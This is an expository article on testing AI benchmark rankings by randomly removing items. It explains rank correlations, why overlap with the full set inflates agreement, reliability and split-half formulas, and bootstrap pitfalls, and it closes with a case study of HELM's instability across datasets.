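# Testing whether a benchmark's model ranking survives the random removal of items

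## How the test works

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models to compare them. Each separately scored unit is an item, such as a multiple-choice question, a programming problem, or a conversation that a judge grades. A model's result is its average score over all the items, and sorting the models by result gives a ranking, often published as a leaderboard. To test the ranking by random item removal, benchmark makers discard some of the items at random, rank the models again on the rest, and measure how closely the new order matches the original. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two orders are identical. Benchmark makers offer a high value as evidence that the ranking does not depend on which items they happened to include.

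### Why the choice of items matters

Almost every benchmark contains only some of the items it could include. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark*, present KINA, a test of 899 questions across 261 narrow academic subjects. About 65 of the questions are on law. Another team with the same brief would have written 65 different law questions, equally good, and some models would have scored a little better on them and others a little worse. Jin and colleagues warn that on a set of roughly a thousand items, even a five-point gap between leading models may disappear with a new draw of items. The problem is greater on smaller sets. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

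Statisticians treat a benchmark's items as a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as drawn from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, builds on the same idea. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The leaderboard already gives the models' order on KINA's 899 questions, apart from any randomness in their answers. The removal test is for people who want to use the ranking to compare models on the wider universe of questions.

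### The procedure

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to shrink benchmarks, sets out the data in the form the test needs. With n items and m models, the steps are as follows.

1. Build a table with one row for each item and one column for each model, and enter in each cell the model's score on that item, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Average each column and sort the models. This gives the full-set ranking.
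2. Choose how many items to keep, k. The share kept is k/n. Jin and colleagues kept 50, 70 and 90 percent.
3. Draw k rows at random, so that every possible set of k items has the same chance, and use those rows for every model.
4. Average each column over the chosen rows and rank the models again.
5. Compute the correlation between this ranking and the full-set ranking.
6. Go back to the complete table, draw a fresh set of rows, and repeat, typically 100 to 1,000 times. Report the mean of the correlations, their spread and the lowest value.

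The test takes little compute because the table already holds every score, so no model has to be run again. The draws vary only the items, so the test doesn't measure how a model's answers to the same question might change from one run to another. Some benchmark makers restrict the draw. Jin and colleagues sampled within each discipline, so that every subsample kept the same mix of law, medicine and engineering as the full set. Such subsamples resemble the full set more closely than unrestricted ones do.

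The rule in step 3 that all models keep the same items makes a large difference. Ling and colleagues show that a random subset is usually a little easier or harder than the full set for all the models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If every model's score rises by three points, the ranking doesn't change. But if each model had its own draw, one could get an easy set and another a hard one, and they could swap places because of the items alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* illustrates this with an exam, where a ten-point gap between two candidates is stronger evidence if both answered exactly the same questions. *BenchBrowser* (2026), which presents a tool for finding benchmark items that suit a particular use, instead subsamples "per model", and separate draws of that kind add noise that a shared subset would avoid.

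Here is one draw that keeps 100 of the 200 items in an invented benchmark. Column d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

| Model | Score, all 200 items | Rank | Score, 100 items | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72.0% | 1 | 75% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 65.5% | 2 | 69% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 61.0% | 3 | 62% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 59.5% | 4 | 64% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 48.0% | 5 | 51% | 5 | 0 | 0 |

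Models score an average of 3 points higher on the subsample than on the full set, but that average shift doesn't affect their ranks. Model D overtakes model C because D gains 4.5 points and C gains only 1, which is enough to reverse C's 1.5-point lead.

### Spearman's and Kendall's correlations

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of scores. When no two models tie, it reduces to

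ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared rank differences. In the example Σd² is 2 and m is 5, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Kendall's correlation, τ, compares how two rankings order each pair of models. The number of pairs they put in opposite orders is subtracted from the number they put in the same order, and the difference is then divided by the total number of pairs, which is m(m − 1)/2 for m models. Five models make ten pairs, so if nine keep their order and one reverses, τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

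The same swap of two neighbours among ten models gives ρ = 1 − 12/990 = 0.988 and τ = (44 − 1)/45 = 0.956. The swap is just as serious, but one reversed pair is a smaller part of a larger panel. Correlations from benchmarks with 10 and 40 models are therefore not comparable, and a ρ is never comparable with a τ.

The two coefficients also measure disorder differently, because τ counts the pairs of models that reverse, while ρ uses the squared change in each model's rank. If every neighbouring pair among ten models swaps (first with second, third with fourth, and so on), five pairs reverse, τ is 0.778 and ρ is 0.939. If instead one model falls five places and the five models it passes each move up one, five pairs again reverse and τ is still 0.778, but ρ drops to 0.818 because squaring gives one long fall more weight than several short ones. Neither coefficient gives extra weight to the top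 of the table. A swap between first and second place lowers each coefficient as much as a swap between ninth and tenth, which is why Jin and colleagues also report how often the leading model stays first.

Ties are common in small subsamples because 50 right-or-wrong items allow only 51 possible scores. Tied models usually receive the average of the ranks they occupy, so two models tied for third place both get rank 3.5. Spearman's correlation is then computed as the ordinary correlation of the ranks, since its short formula is no longer exact. For Kendall's correlation, the τ-b version corrects for ties. Without the correction, tied pairs add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so τ cannot reach 1.

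Jin and colleagues use the symbol ρ for the share of items kept, and Ling and colleagues use it for the correlation between different models' errors, so neither use refers to Spearman's rank correlation.

Spearman's formula can also convert a published correlation back into places. If D is the typical move in places (the square root of the average d²), then ρ = 1 − 6D²/(m² − 1). *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 AI systems as emotional companions and applied the removal test to the 496 items of its English version, with 100 draws at each size. The first four columns below come from its results or follow directly from them, and the last two convert the correlations into places.

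| Items kept | Share kept | Mean ρ | Lowest ρ | Typical move at the mean ρ | Typical move in the worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 0.971 | 0.939 | 1.9 places | 2.8 places |
| 150 | 30% | 0.980 | 0.953 | 1.6 places | 2.5 places |
| 200 | 40% | 0.987 | 0.969 | 1.3 places | 2.0 places |
| 300 | 60% | 0.993 | 0.981 | 1.0 place | 1.6 places |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ranking "saturates" at about 200 items. This is a fair description of the broad order, since strong systems do not become weak ones. It is much less useful for choosing between two systems with adjacent ranks, because a move of one place reverses them. The lowest value should also be read with caution, because 1,000 draws will generally produce a lower one than 100.

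### Drawing with and without replacement

The procedure above draws items without replacement, so the k items drawn are all different. Statisticians call the result a subsample. The bootstrap, a standard method for estimating uncertainty, draws with replacement, which means each item goes back into the pool before the next draw. The researcher usually makes as many draws as the benchmark has items. For a large benchmark, a bootstrap sample contains about 63 percent of the items, some of them more than once, and omits the other 37 percent.

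The two methods disturb the scores by different amounts. For a subsample, Ling and colleagues give the typical error relative to the full-set score as proportional to

√((n − k) / (k(n − 1)))

while for a full-size bootstrap sample it is proportional to √(1/n). At a share kept of one half the two are practically equal. At 10 percent the subsample's error is about three times the bootstrap's, and at 90 percent it is about a third. When k equals n the subsample is the full set, the error is zero and ρ is 1 whatever the quality of the benchmark. A bootstrap sample of the same size still varies.

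Comparing a removal test with the bootstrap shows how demanding the test was. The bootstrap imitates collecting n new items from the wider universe of items. Keeping half the items changes the scores by about as much as the bootstrap does. Keeping 90 percent changes them far less, so a high correlation at 90 percent is weak evidence about how the models would rank on a new set of items.

Papers often use the word "bootstrap" both for drawing random subsets of items and for resampling items with replacement. Jin and colleagues call their test a "nonparametric bootstrap", although each round takes a subsample of at most 90 percent of the items. Liu and colleagues use the term "bootstrap sub-sampling". *SemBench* (2026), on testing models' semantic abilities, reports "bootstrapping over 100 iterations" on random subsets of 50 to 1,000 instances from a test set of 1,000. *Judging by the Cover*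 (2026), which examines a benchmark of truthfulness, reports its results on random subsets separately from a confidence interval computed with an item bootstrap. When a paper says only "bootstrap", the reader has to check how many items are in each draw and whether an item could be drawn twice.

### Comparing with the full set or with another subsample

Most versions of the test compare each subsample with the full set. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), for example, defines agreement as Spearman's correlation between results on k items and results on all of them. Every item in the subsample counts towards both rankings, which raises the correlation even where the models do not really differ.

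The test can also compare two subsamples with each other, instead of comparing one with the full set. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for grading benchmarks, computes a stability score by taking 100 samples of the items, ranking the models on each, and averaging Kendall's correlation over all 4,950 pairs of rankings. *BenchBrowser* makes both comparisons. It uses the agreement between a subset and the full set as a ceiling, the best one could expect from fewer items, and the agreement between two subsets as a measure of how repeatable a ranking is at that size. The two values were fairly close on most of its tasks. In general, comparing two subsamples should give the lower figure, since both rankings contain sampling error.

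Two separate draws still share items. If each keeps half of KINA's 899 questions, about 225 questions will be in both, or half of each subsample. If each keeps 10 percent, the overlap falls to about nine questions out of 90. To avoid any overlap, the researcher has to split the items into two groups that share none, so each group can hold at most half the benchmark.

### Self-consistency, reliability and validity

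What all these comparisons measure is self-consistency, in the sense of agreement between a benchmark's full-set ranking and the rankings that parts of the same benchmark give. (In research on language models "self-consistency" is also the name of an unrelated method, in which a model answers the same question several times and the majority answer wins.)

Self-consistency bears on reliability, an older idea from educational testing. Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, a technical report on American school tests, gives the principle: students of the same ability should get the same results regardless of the specific items each one takes. For a benchmark, reliability is the share of the variation in models' scores that comes from lasting differences between the models and not from the choice of items:

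R = V(models) / (V(models) + V(items))

where V stands for variance. If lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of 5 points and the choice of items adds an error of 3 points, R is 25/34, or 0.74. Four times as many items would cut the error to 1.5 points and raise R to 0.92. So would a more varied panel: with the original items but models whose abilities spread over 15 points, R is 0.96. Reliability therefore belongs to a benchmark together with a particular set of models.

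Validity is whether a benchmark measures what its makers intend it to measure. A benchmark can be highly reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can give the same wrong weight every morning. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter software tests for SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that uses automatic software tests to check whether an AI agent has fixed a fault. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of these, and the agent in first place fell to fifth. Removing tasks at random from the original benchmark could not have revealed this, because a random subsample contains weak software tests in about the same proportion as the full set.

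## What the test shows when the models do not differ

The removal test compares a subsample with the full set that contains it, and this overlap alone makes the two rankings agree. Suppose ten models are equally good, so that their full-set scores differ only because each happened to do well on some items and badly on others. A subsample with 90 percent of the items keeps about 90 percent of those chance results, so it will rank the models in much the same order. The correlation between the two rankings will be high, even though a fresh set of items would rank the models in an unrelated order.

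### How much agreement shared items produce

To work out how high, split a model's score on an item into three parts:

score = the model's general level + the item's easiness + a remainder

The remainder is how much better or worse a model does on an item than the other two parts would predict. Easiness shifts all models' scores equally, as Ling and colleagues describe, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and only the remainders can make two models swap ranks.

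Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that divides the variation in scores by source, makes the same distinction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, counts only the components that change the rank order as relative error. Shifts that move all scores together count only towards absolute error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) applies the theory to benchmarks, where AI systems are the things measured. The error in its reliability formula includes how the differences between systems vary from item to item, but not how hard the items are.

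Now suppose that all models have the same general level, and that the remainders are independent with variance σ². The error in a full-set average has variance σ²/n, and the error in a subsample average has variance σ²/k. Each of the k shared items adds σ²/(nk) to the covariance of the two averages, which makes σ²/n in total. Their correlation is therefore

r = (σ²/n) / √(σ²/n × σ²/k) = √(k/n)

*Subscale/total correlations* (Evans, 2021) gives this result for psychological questionnaires, where researchers often correlate a part with the whole. Evans simulated 5,000 people giving unrelated random answers to 12 questions, divided into three scales of four. The formula predicts a correlation of √(4/12), or 0.577, between each scale and the total. The simulated values were 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, although the scales were almost uncorrelated with one another.

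These are correlations of scores, but if the scores are roughly normal and the panel is large, standard formulas convert them to rank correlations: ρ = (6/π)·arcsin(r/2) and τ = (2/π)·arcsin(r). A randomly chosen pair of models reverses order with probability arccos(r)/π. For models that do not differ at all, the expected results are as follows.

| Share kept | r | ρ | τ | Pairs that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
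| 90% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 15% |
| 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 40% |

When the models are equal, a test that removes a tenth of the items therefore has an expected ρ of 0.94, not zero. The expected value is a little lower when there are few models. For m models it is ((m − 2)ρ + 3τ)/(m + 1), with ρ and τ taken from the table, so ten equal models would average 0.90 with 90 percent of the items kept, 0.84 with 80 percent and 0.64 with half.

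*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) re-examines methods meant to help AI systems answer questions about long videos. Two comparisons on 900 questions gave differences of 1.2 and 1.7 percentage points. The researchers then drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions, and the difference changed sign in 36 percent of the draws for the first comparison and 32 percent for the second. If two methods had no real difference, the sign would change on average in arccos(√(200/900))/π of the draws, or 34 percent. The differences may still be real, but these subsets provide no evidence that they are.

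### Adding real differences between the models

Let the models' general levels vary with variance V. The reliability of the full set is then R = V/(V + σ²/n). The covariance between the subsample and the full set rises to V + σ²/n, and the correlation becomes

r = 1/√(R + (1 − R)·n/k)

With R = 0 this is √(k/n) again, and with R = 1 it is 1 at any share kept.

Researchers in educational testing derived the same formula in a different way. Angoff (1953), in *Test Reliability and Effective Test Length*, showed that the squared correlation between a part of an exam and the whole exam equals the reliability of the part divided by the reliability of the whole. The Spearman–Brown formula, published in 1910, gives the reliability of a shortened exam as R/(R + (1 − R)·n/k). Dividing that by R and taking the square root gives the expression above. Tucker (1951), in *Part-Whole Correlations and Test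 Reliability*, had already tabulated the correlations to expect for different reliabilities and part sizes, and proposed using the table in reverse to estimate an exam's reliability. Both papers are about exam scores, so applying their results to rankings of AI models requires converting r to ρ, which assumes roughly normal scores.

The next table gives the expected ρ for a large panel at several reliabilities.

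| Share kept | R = 0 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.9 | R = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| 80% | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.974 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| 50% | 0.690 | 0.803 | 0.905 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| 20% | 0.431 | 0.559 | 0.729 | 0.833 | 0.905 |
| 10% | 0.303 | 0.410 | 0.580 | 0.709 | 0.818 |

In the top row, ρ ranges only from 0.944 for a worthless ranking to 0.997 for an excellent one. A ρ of 0.97 with 10 percent of items removed means that half of the variation in the benchmark's scores comes from the choice of items.

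Solving the formula for R turns a published correlation into a reliability:

R = (n/k − 1/r²) / (n/k − 1)

Spearman's ρ must first be converted to r with r = 2·sin(πρ/6). If a benchmark has ρ = 0.99 after losing 10 percent of its items, then r is 0.991, 1/r² is 1.018 and n/k is 1.111, so R = (1.111 − 1.018)/(1.111 − 1), or about 0.83. If a second benchmark has ρ = 0.95 after losing half its items, then r is 0.954, 1/r² is 1.098 and n/k is 2, so R = (2 − 1.098)/(2 − 1), or about 0.90. The second benchmark's ranking is more reliable even though its correlation is lower.

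Reliability also indicates how well the ranking would hold up on new items, because two separate sets of n items drawn from the same universe would give scores that correlate at R. When the scores are converted to ranks, the first benchmark and a new set of items would agree at a ρ of about 0.82, with 19 percent of model pairs in opposite orders. For the second benchmark, the figures are 0.89 and 14 percent.

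Converting the result of a test that removed few items is imprecise, because the formula divides by n/k − 1, which is then close to zero. A published 0.99 could have been rounded from any value between 0.985 and 0.995. If the test kept 90 percent of the items, those values give a reliability R anywhere from 0.75 to 0.92. Rounding matters much less if the test kept half the items, where a published 0.95 gives an R between 0.89 and 0.91.

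We can check the formula against the CompanionBench results in the previous section, because Liu and colleagues reported mean correlations at four sample sizes. If the formula is sound, all four should give about the same reliability. Keeping 100, 150, 200 and 300 of the 496 items gives R of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98. The broad order of the 28 systems is therefore very reliable, and the rise in ρ from 0.971 to 0.993 is what the formula predicts if reliability stays the same while more items are kept.

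A benchmark maker who has the table of scores can also calculate R without drawing any subsamples. Angoff derives a formula of the same form as Kuder and Richardson's formula 20, a standard way to get an exam's reliability from a single sitting:

R = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Each item variance is the variance of the models' scores on that item, and a model's total score is the sum of its item scores. More draws make the average correlation more precise for this table of scores but add no information about other items.

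### Two halves that share no items

Psychologists often shorten intelligence tests and need to know how well the short form can replace the long one, so they have long known that overlap between the two inflates their correlation. Aubry and Bourdin (2018), in *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children*, built short forms from two or four of the ten core parts of a children's test. They took the short-form scores from children who had sat the entire test, so any error in a child's result on a shared part went into both scores. They call the resulting correlation "artificially increased" and subtract the shared error, using a formula that dates back to the psychologist Levy, before judging the short form.

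Angoff also treats the case in which the short test shares no items with the long one. The squared correlation is then the product of the two reliabilities instead of their ratio, so the correlation without overlap is R times the correlation with overlap. If a benchmark has R = 0.5 and its short version is nine tenths as long, the short version correlates with the full set at 0.97 when its items come from the full set, and at 0.49 when its items are new.

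A benchmark maker rarely has new items, but can divide the existing ones into two random halves that share none, rank the models on each half, and correlate the results. This is the split-half method. When models do not differ, the expected correlation is zero. Each half has only half the items, so the correlation h between them understates the reliability of the full benchmark, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

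R = 2h/(1 + h)

Researchers usually average over many random splits, because a single split may be lucky. AI evaluators also use the method for other kinds of sampling. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) splits repeated trials of the same questions to see whether a model's instability is reproducible. The lowest of its eight split-half correlations on the MMLU-Pro benchmark was 0.60, which the correction raises to 0.75. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) splits human survey respondents 1,000 times and ranks the survey questions in each half. The two rankings correlated at ρ = 0.98 when questions were ranked by average answer, but at only 0.35 when they were ranked by an ideology measure, or about 0.52 after correction. The paper notes that the correction is only approximate for rank correlations. Strictly, one should convert ρ to r, apply the formula, and convert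 back.

If the rankings from two halves have a correlation of h, the correlation between a half and the full set is r = √((1 + h)/2), which is at least 0.71 for any h from 0 to 1. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) ranks 40 language models that act as judges by an angle calculated from their ratings, and compares the rankings from random halves of the items over 200 draws. For three rating tasks, the average correlations between halves were 0.96, 0.97 and 0.74. On another set of ratings, the judges hardly differed. Their angles had a standard deviation of 1.6 degrees, while the uncertainty interval for a single judge was 6.3 degrees wide, and the correlation between halves was about zero. Comparing each half with the full set would have given about 0.99, 0.99, 0.93 and 0.71 for the four sets of ratings. The 0.71 could be mistaken for moderate agreement, but it would come entirely from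 the items that the half shares with the full set.

Some researchers instead want to know how well the published ranking matches the models' true order. For search engines, *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) proposes estimators of the rank correlation between systems' observed average scores and their true averages, which nobody can observe. In the simple model used here, the correlation between observed and true scores is √R. When R is high, this happens to be close to the correlation the removal test gives with half the items kept. At R = 0.9, the two are 0.949 and 0.953. The gap widens as R falls, with values of 0.71 and 0.82 at R = 0.5, and 0 and 0.71 at R = 0.

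### What happens with the bootstrap

As noted earlier, a full-size bootstrap sample disturbs the scores about as much as removing half the items. *Observations on Bagging* (Buja and Stuetzle, 2006), a study of averaging estimates over many resamples, gives the general rule that keeping a share a of the data without replacement has much the same effect as drawing a/(1 − a) times the size of the data with replacement. Removing 10 percent of a 1,000-item benchmark therefore disturbs the ranking about as little as drawing 9,000 items with replacement.

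When the models do not differ, the bootstrap gives a ρ of about 0.69, the same as removing half the items. In *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009), Hall and Miller prove that the full-size bootstrap does not converge on the right distribution of ranks when some of the things ranked are tied or nearly tied, however much data there is. This is because it treats the gaps between observed scores as real, although they are partly luck. Hall and Miller give an example with five equal competitors, each of which should have an average rank of 3 with a variance of 2. If one competitor's observed score is one standard error above the rest, its average rank over bootstrap samples is 1.95 with a variance of 1.4, so the bootstrap places it too high and understates the uncertainty in its rank.

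Hall and Miller's remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws fewer than n items with replacement (m is the number of items drawn, not the number of models). Smaller draws add more noise, which outweighs the accidental gaps. They tried it on a ranking of 75 schools in New South Wales by the share of exams in which students earned a credit. The ordinary bootstrap gave 95 percent intervals that averaged more than 14 places wide. Drawing 35.5 percent of the exams at each school made the intervals 58 percent longer on average, and the widest covered 81 percent of the possible ranks. By Buja and Stuetzle's rule, keeping about 26 percent of a benchmark's items, drawn without replacement, would have a similar effect.

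This is a reason to remove more items than most benchmark makers do, but smaller draws also make real gaps look doubtful. The m-out-of-n bootstrap gives the right answer when each gap is either much larger than the noise in the small draw or much smaller than the noise in the full set. A leaderboard usually has many gaps between these two extremes, and no single draw size suits them all.

Hall and Miller also raise a concern about resampling the same cases for every competitor. In their genetic examples, resampling the same people for every gene can create misleading links between genes that are nearly independent. But language models' scores are strongly dependent, so resampling the same items for every model remains the better choice.

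Other statisticians have reached the same conclusion about near-ties. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) warns that simple bootstrap intervals for the ranks of academic journals are too narrow when the journals have similar scores. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap intervals for ranks altogether, because hospitals and schools often differ little.

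A safer method starts from the differences between pairs. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024), which ranks political parties, builds simultaneous confidence intervals for these differences and derives the ranks from them. Applied to a benchmark, the method counts how many models are clearly better than a given model and how many are clearly worse. If 3 of 20 models are clearly better and 10 are clearly worse, the model's rank lies between 4 and 10. The method still works when models are tied, because it leaves their order unresolved. *csranks* (2024) presents free software to calculate such intervals.

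### When the assumptions fail

The formulas assume many models, roughly normal scores and independent items. They need many models because R depends on how much the models differ, which is hard to estimate from only a few. Anand found that even with 42 systems, the uncertainty interval for the variance between systems was wider than the estimate. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference between two systems that the benchmark can detect. This measure does not depend on that variance, and its interval was about 7 percent either way.

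Scores are far from normally distributed when a panel contains strong models and weak ones with nothing in between. For example, a panel might have five strong models and five weak ones, with no lasting differences within either group. Removing 10 percent of the items gives an expected ρ of about 0.97, and the reliability of the scores can be close to 1 if the two groups are far enough apart. But a new set of items would put the top five in a random order, so the leader would have a one in five chance of staying first. The ρ between the old and new rankings would average only 0.76.

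Independence fails most often because items come in groups, such as several questions about one document. A model that misreads the document tends to miss all of them. Suppose each group has c items, and a model's remainders on two items in the same group correlate at w. The variance of the error in the full-set score is then 1 + (c − 1)w times what it would be with independent items. Removing single items at random reveals almost none of this extra error, because nearly every document still has questions in the subsample. The true gap between R and 1 is therefore larger than the formula gives, by the same factor. With ten questions per document and w = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and an apparent reliability of 0.90 is really 0.72. In the same example, models with no lasting differences would reach a ρ of about 0.85 with half the items kept, instead of 0.69.

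The remedy is to remove whole groups of items. The long-video study had 900 questions about 300 videos. The smaller evaluation that prompted the check used the first 200 questions in the benchmark's order, which covered 67 videos, while a random draw of 200 would cover about 160. If a method's successes cluster by video, random draws of questions understate the noise in that smaller evaluation.

A group can also be an entire benchmark. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests models on four safety benchmarks with four kinds of scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work. Differences in how models performed from one benchmark to another made up 58.8 percent of the variance, and the reliability of the models' positions across benchmarks and scaffolds was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88. Removing half the pooled questions at random would leave all four benchmarks in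 almost every draw, so most of that variation would not appear.

Benchmarks graded by a single language model have a similar problem. If the judge favours the style of certain systems, it will do so on every item, and this bias will appear in the removal test as a lasting difference between the systems. Anand used 350,000 judgments to separate the judge's bias from differences between the systems. When answers were scored from 0 to 5, the reliability of MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, could not rise above 0.80 with one judge, however many items it had. The limit was 0.60 when the pool of possible judges included weaker and older models, and 0.986 when judges instead compared two answers directly, in both orders.

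## HELM: removing questions compared with removing whole datasets

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a benchmark that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022. It combines existing datasets on question answering, news summaries, film reviews and other subjects into one ranking. That ranking depends on which datasets HELM includes and which items each dataset contains. The usual removal test varies only the items. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues varied both in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (2023), an early systematic study of the problem for language models. They found that HELM's ranking was stable when they changed the items but not when they changed the datasets.

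### Decision Impact on Reliability

Running one model on all of HELM could cost over $10,000 or take over 4,000 hours of processor time, so Perlitz and colleagues at IBM wanted to know what HELM's users could leave out without changing the conclusions. They used the published scores of 37 models on HELM version 0.2.2. The ranking was based on about 65,000 items in 16 core "scenarios", HELM's name for tests that each contain one dataset or several related ones.

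Their measure is called Decision Impact on Reliability, or DIoR. A "decision" is any choice the benchmark's makers could reasonably have made differently, such as the selection of these 16 scenarios. The calculation has four steps.

1. Pick the decision to test, for instance the choice of items or the choice of scenarios.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of those units.
3. Score the models on the sample and measure how well the result agrees with the original one.
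4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the lower end of the 95 percent interval of the agreement values.

If the interval comes from percentiles, DIoR is roughly the 25th-lowest of the 1,000 values. It is therefore stricter than the mean correlation that most benchmark makers report.

People use a benchmark for different purposes, so Perlitz and colleagues measured agreement in three ways.

| Aim | Measure of agreement |
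|---|---|
| Full ranking | Kendall's correlation between the original and resampled rankings |
| Best model | How often the top two models swap places |
| Model quality | The absolute change in a model's overall score |

For the best model, they ran the test five times and removed the leader after each run, so the result would not depend on one pair of models. They also tried a version of Kendall's correlation that gives more weight to the highest-ranked models, and the trends were similar.

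### Stable across items, unstable across scenarios

When Perlitz and colleagues resampled the items, the full ranking and the models' scores were both highly reliable. Using a tenth of the items in each scenario gave nearly the same ranking as using the full set. Even keeping only one item in 400 sorted the models into the same small groups.

Resampling the scenarios gave low reliability for all three aims, and reliability dropped sharply as the number of scenarios fell. A bootstrap sample of 16 scenarios contains about ten different ones, all of which also count towards the original ranking. This overlap raises the agreement between the two rankings, so a ranking from 16 entirely new scenarios would probably agree with HELM's even less.

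The practical advice is therefore to save money by dropping items rather than datasets. Some benchmark makers publish a "lite" version with fewer datasets, which Perlitz and colleagues call ill-advised. Their own cheaper version, Flash-HELM, cuts the number of items and needs up to 200 times less computation.

The best model was hard to identify even with every item included. Neighbouring models often swapped places, and pairs at the top of the table did so 22 percent of the time. A full-size bootstrap reverses two equally good models in about 25 percent of draws on average, so HELM's results gave little reason to prefer the leader to the runner-up. The researchers conclude that discussing HELM's top model "is pointless". Models two places apart were easier to distinguish, and a quarter of the computation kept their average swap rate below 5 percent. For models much further apart, a hundredth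 of the computation was enough.

The swap rate at the top fell from 22 to 14 percent when Perlitz and colleagues counted each of HELM's 40 datasets separately instead of combining them into 16 scenarios. HELM's makers had grouped the datasets so that no single skill would count too heavily. But model rankings from datasets in the same scenario were no more alike than those from datasets in different scenarios, so the grouping made the benchmark's ranking less reliable without an obvious benefit.

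### How a low-ranked model can change the leader

HELM's datasets use different scoring scales, which makes a plain average hard to interpret, so HELM ranked models by mean win rate. A model's win rate in a scenario is the share of the other models that it beats, and its mean win rate is the average over all scenarios. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) defend this choice in *HELM Lite*, a smaller successor to the original benchmark, on the grounds that win rates mean the same thing whatever the units. They concede that a mean win rate depends on which models are in the comparison.

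Perlitz and colleagues give an example with two models, A and B, and three datasets. The table adds a second weak model, D.

| Model | Scores on the three datasets | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate with C added | Win rate with C and D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| B | 12, 12, 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | – | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| D | 8.5, 8.5, 8.5 | – | – | 0.11 |

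B leads A when they are the only two models, ties with A when C is added, and trails A when D is added too, although neither A's nor B's scores change. C and D lose to A on every dataset but beat B on the third, so each of them adds more to A's win rate than to B's.

The top two models in HELM, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included Cohere Medium, a much lower-ranked model. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because developers often release one model in several sizes, and the largest version tends to beat the smaller ones on every dataset.

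Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply voting theory by treating datasets as voters and models as candidates. Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies, so no method that combines only the datasets' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Win rates violate the condition that adding a third candidate should not change the order of the other two. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models on each of eleven leaderboards and searched for lower-ranked models whose inclusion would change their order most. On more than half of the leaderboards, some model moved by at least half the maximum possible distance. This is a worst case, because Zhang and Hardt chose the added models to disrupt the order.

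Removing items cannot reveal the problem, because the panel of models stays the same in every draw. A benchmark maker who uses win rates should also remove models and check whether the others change order. Another option is to rank models by mean score, which doesn't change when another model is added. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) reports mean scores.

### Why removing single items misses the effect of a dataset

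Suppose a benchmark has 16 datasets of 1,000 items each, and a researcher removes half of the 16,000 items at random. Almost every draw will keep between 450 and 550 items from each dataset. If one dataset happens to suit a particular model, that model will keep the same advantage in the ranking from every subsample.

To put numbers on this, add one more part to a model's score on an item:

score = general level + easiness + strength on this dataset + remainder

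Strength on a dataset is how much better or worse a model does there than its general level predicts. If it has variance g² and the remainder has variance σ², then with G datasets and n items in total, all datasets being the same size, the error in a model's average has variance

g²/G + σ²/n

More items reduce only the second term. The first term shrinks only when there are more datasets.

This example uses standard deviations of 5 points for general levels, 8 points for strengths on particular datasets, and 45 points for remainders, a realistic figure for items marked right or wrong. Reliability R here is the share of variance that would carry over to new datasets.

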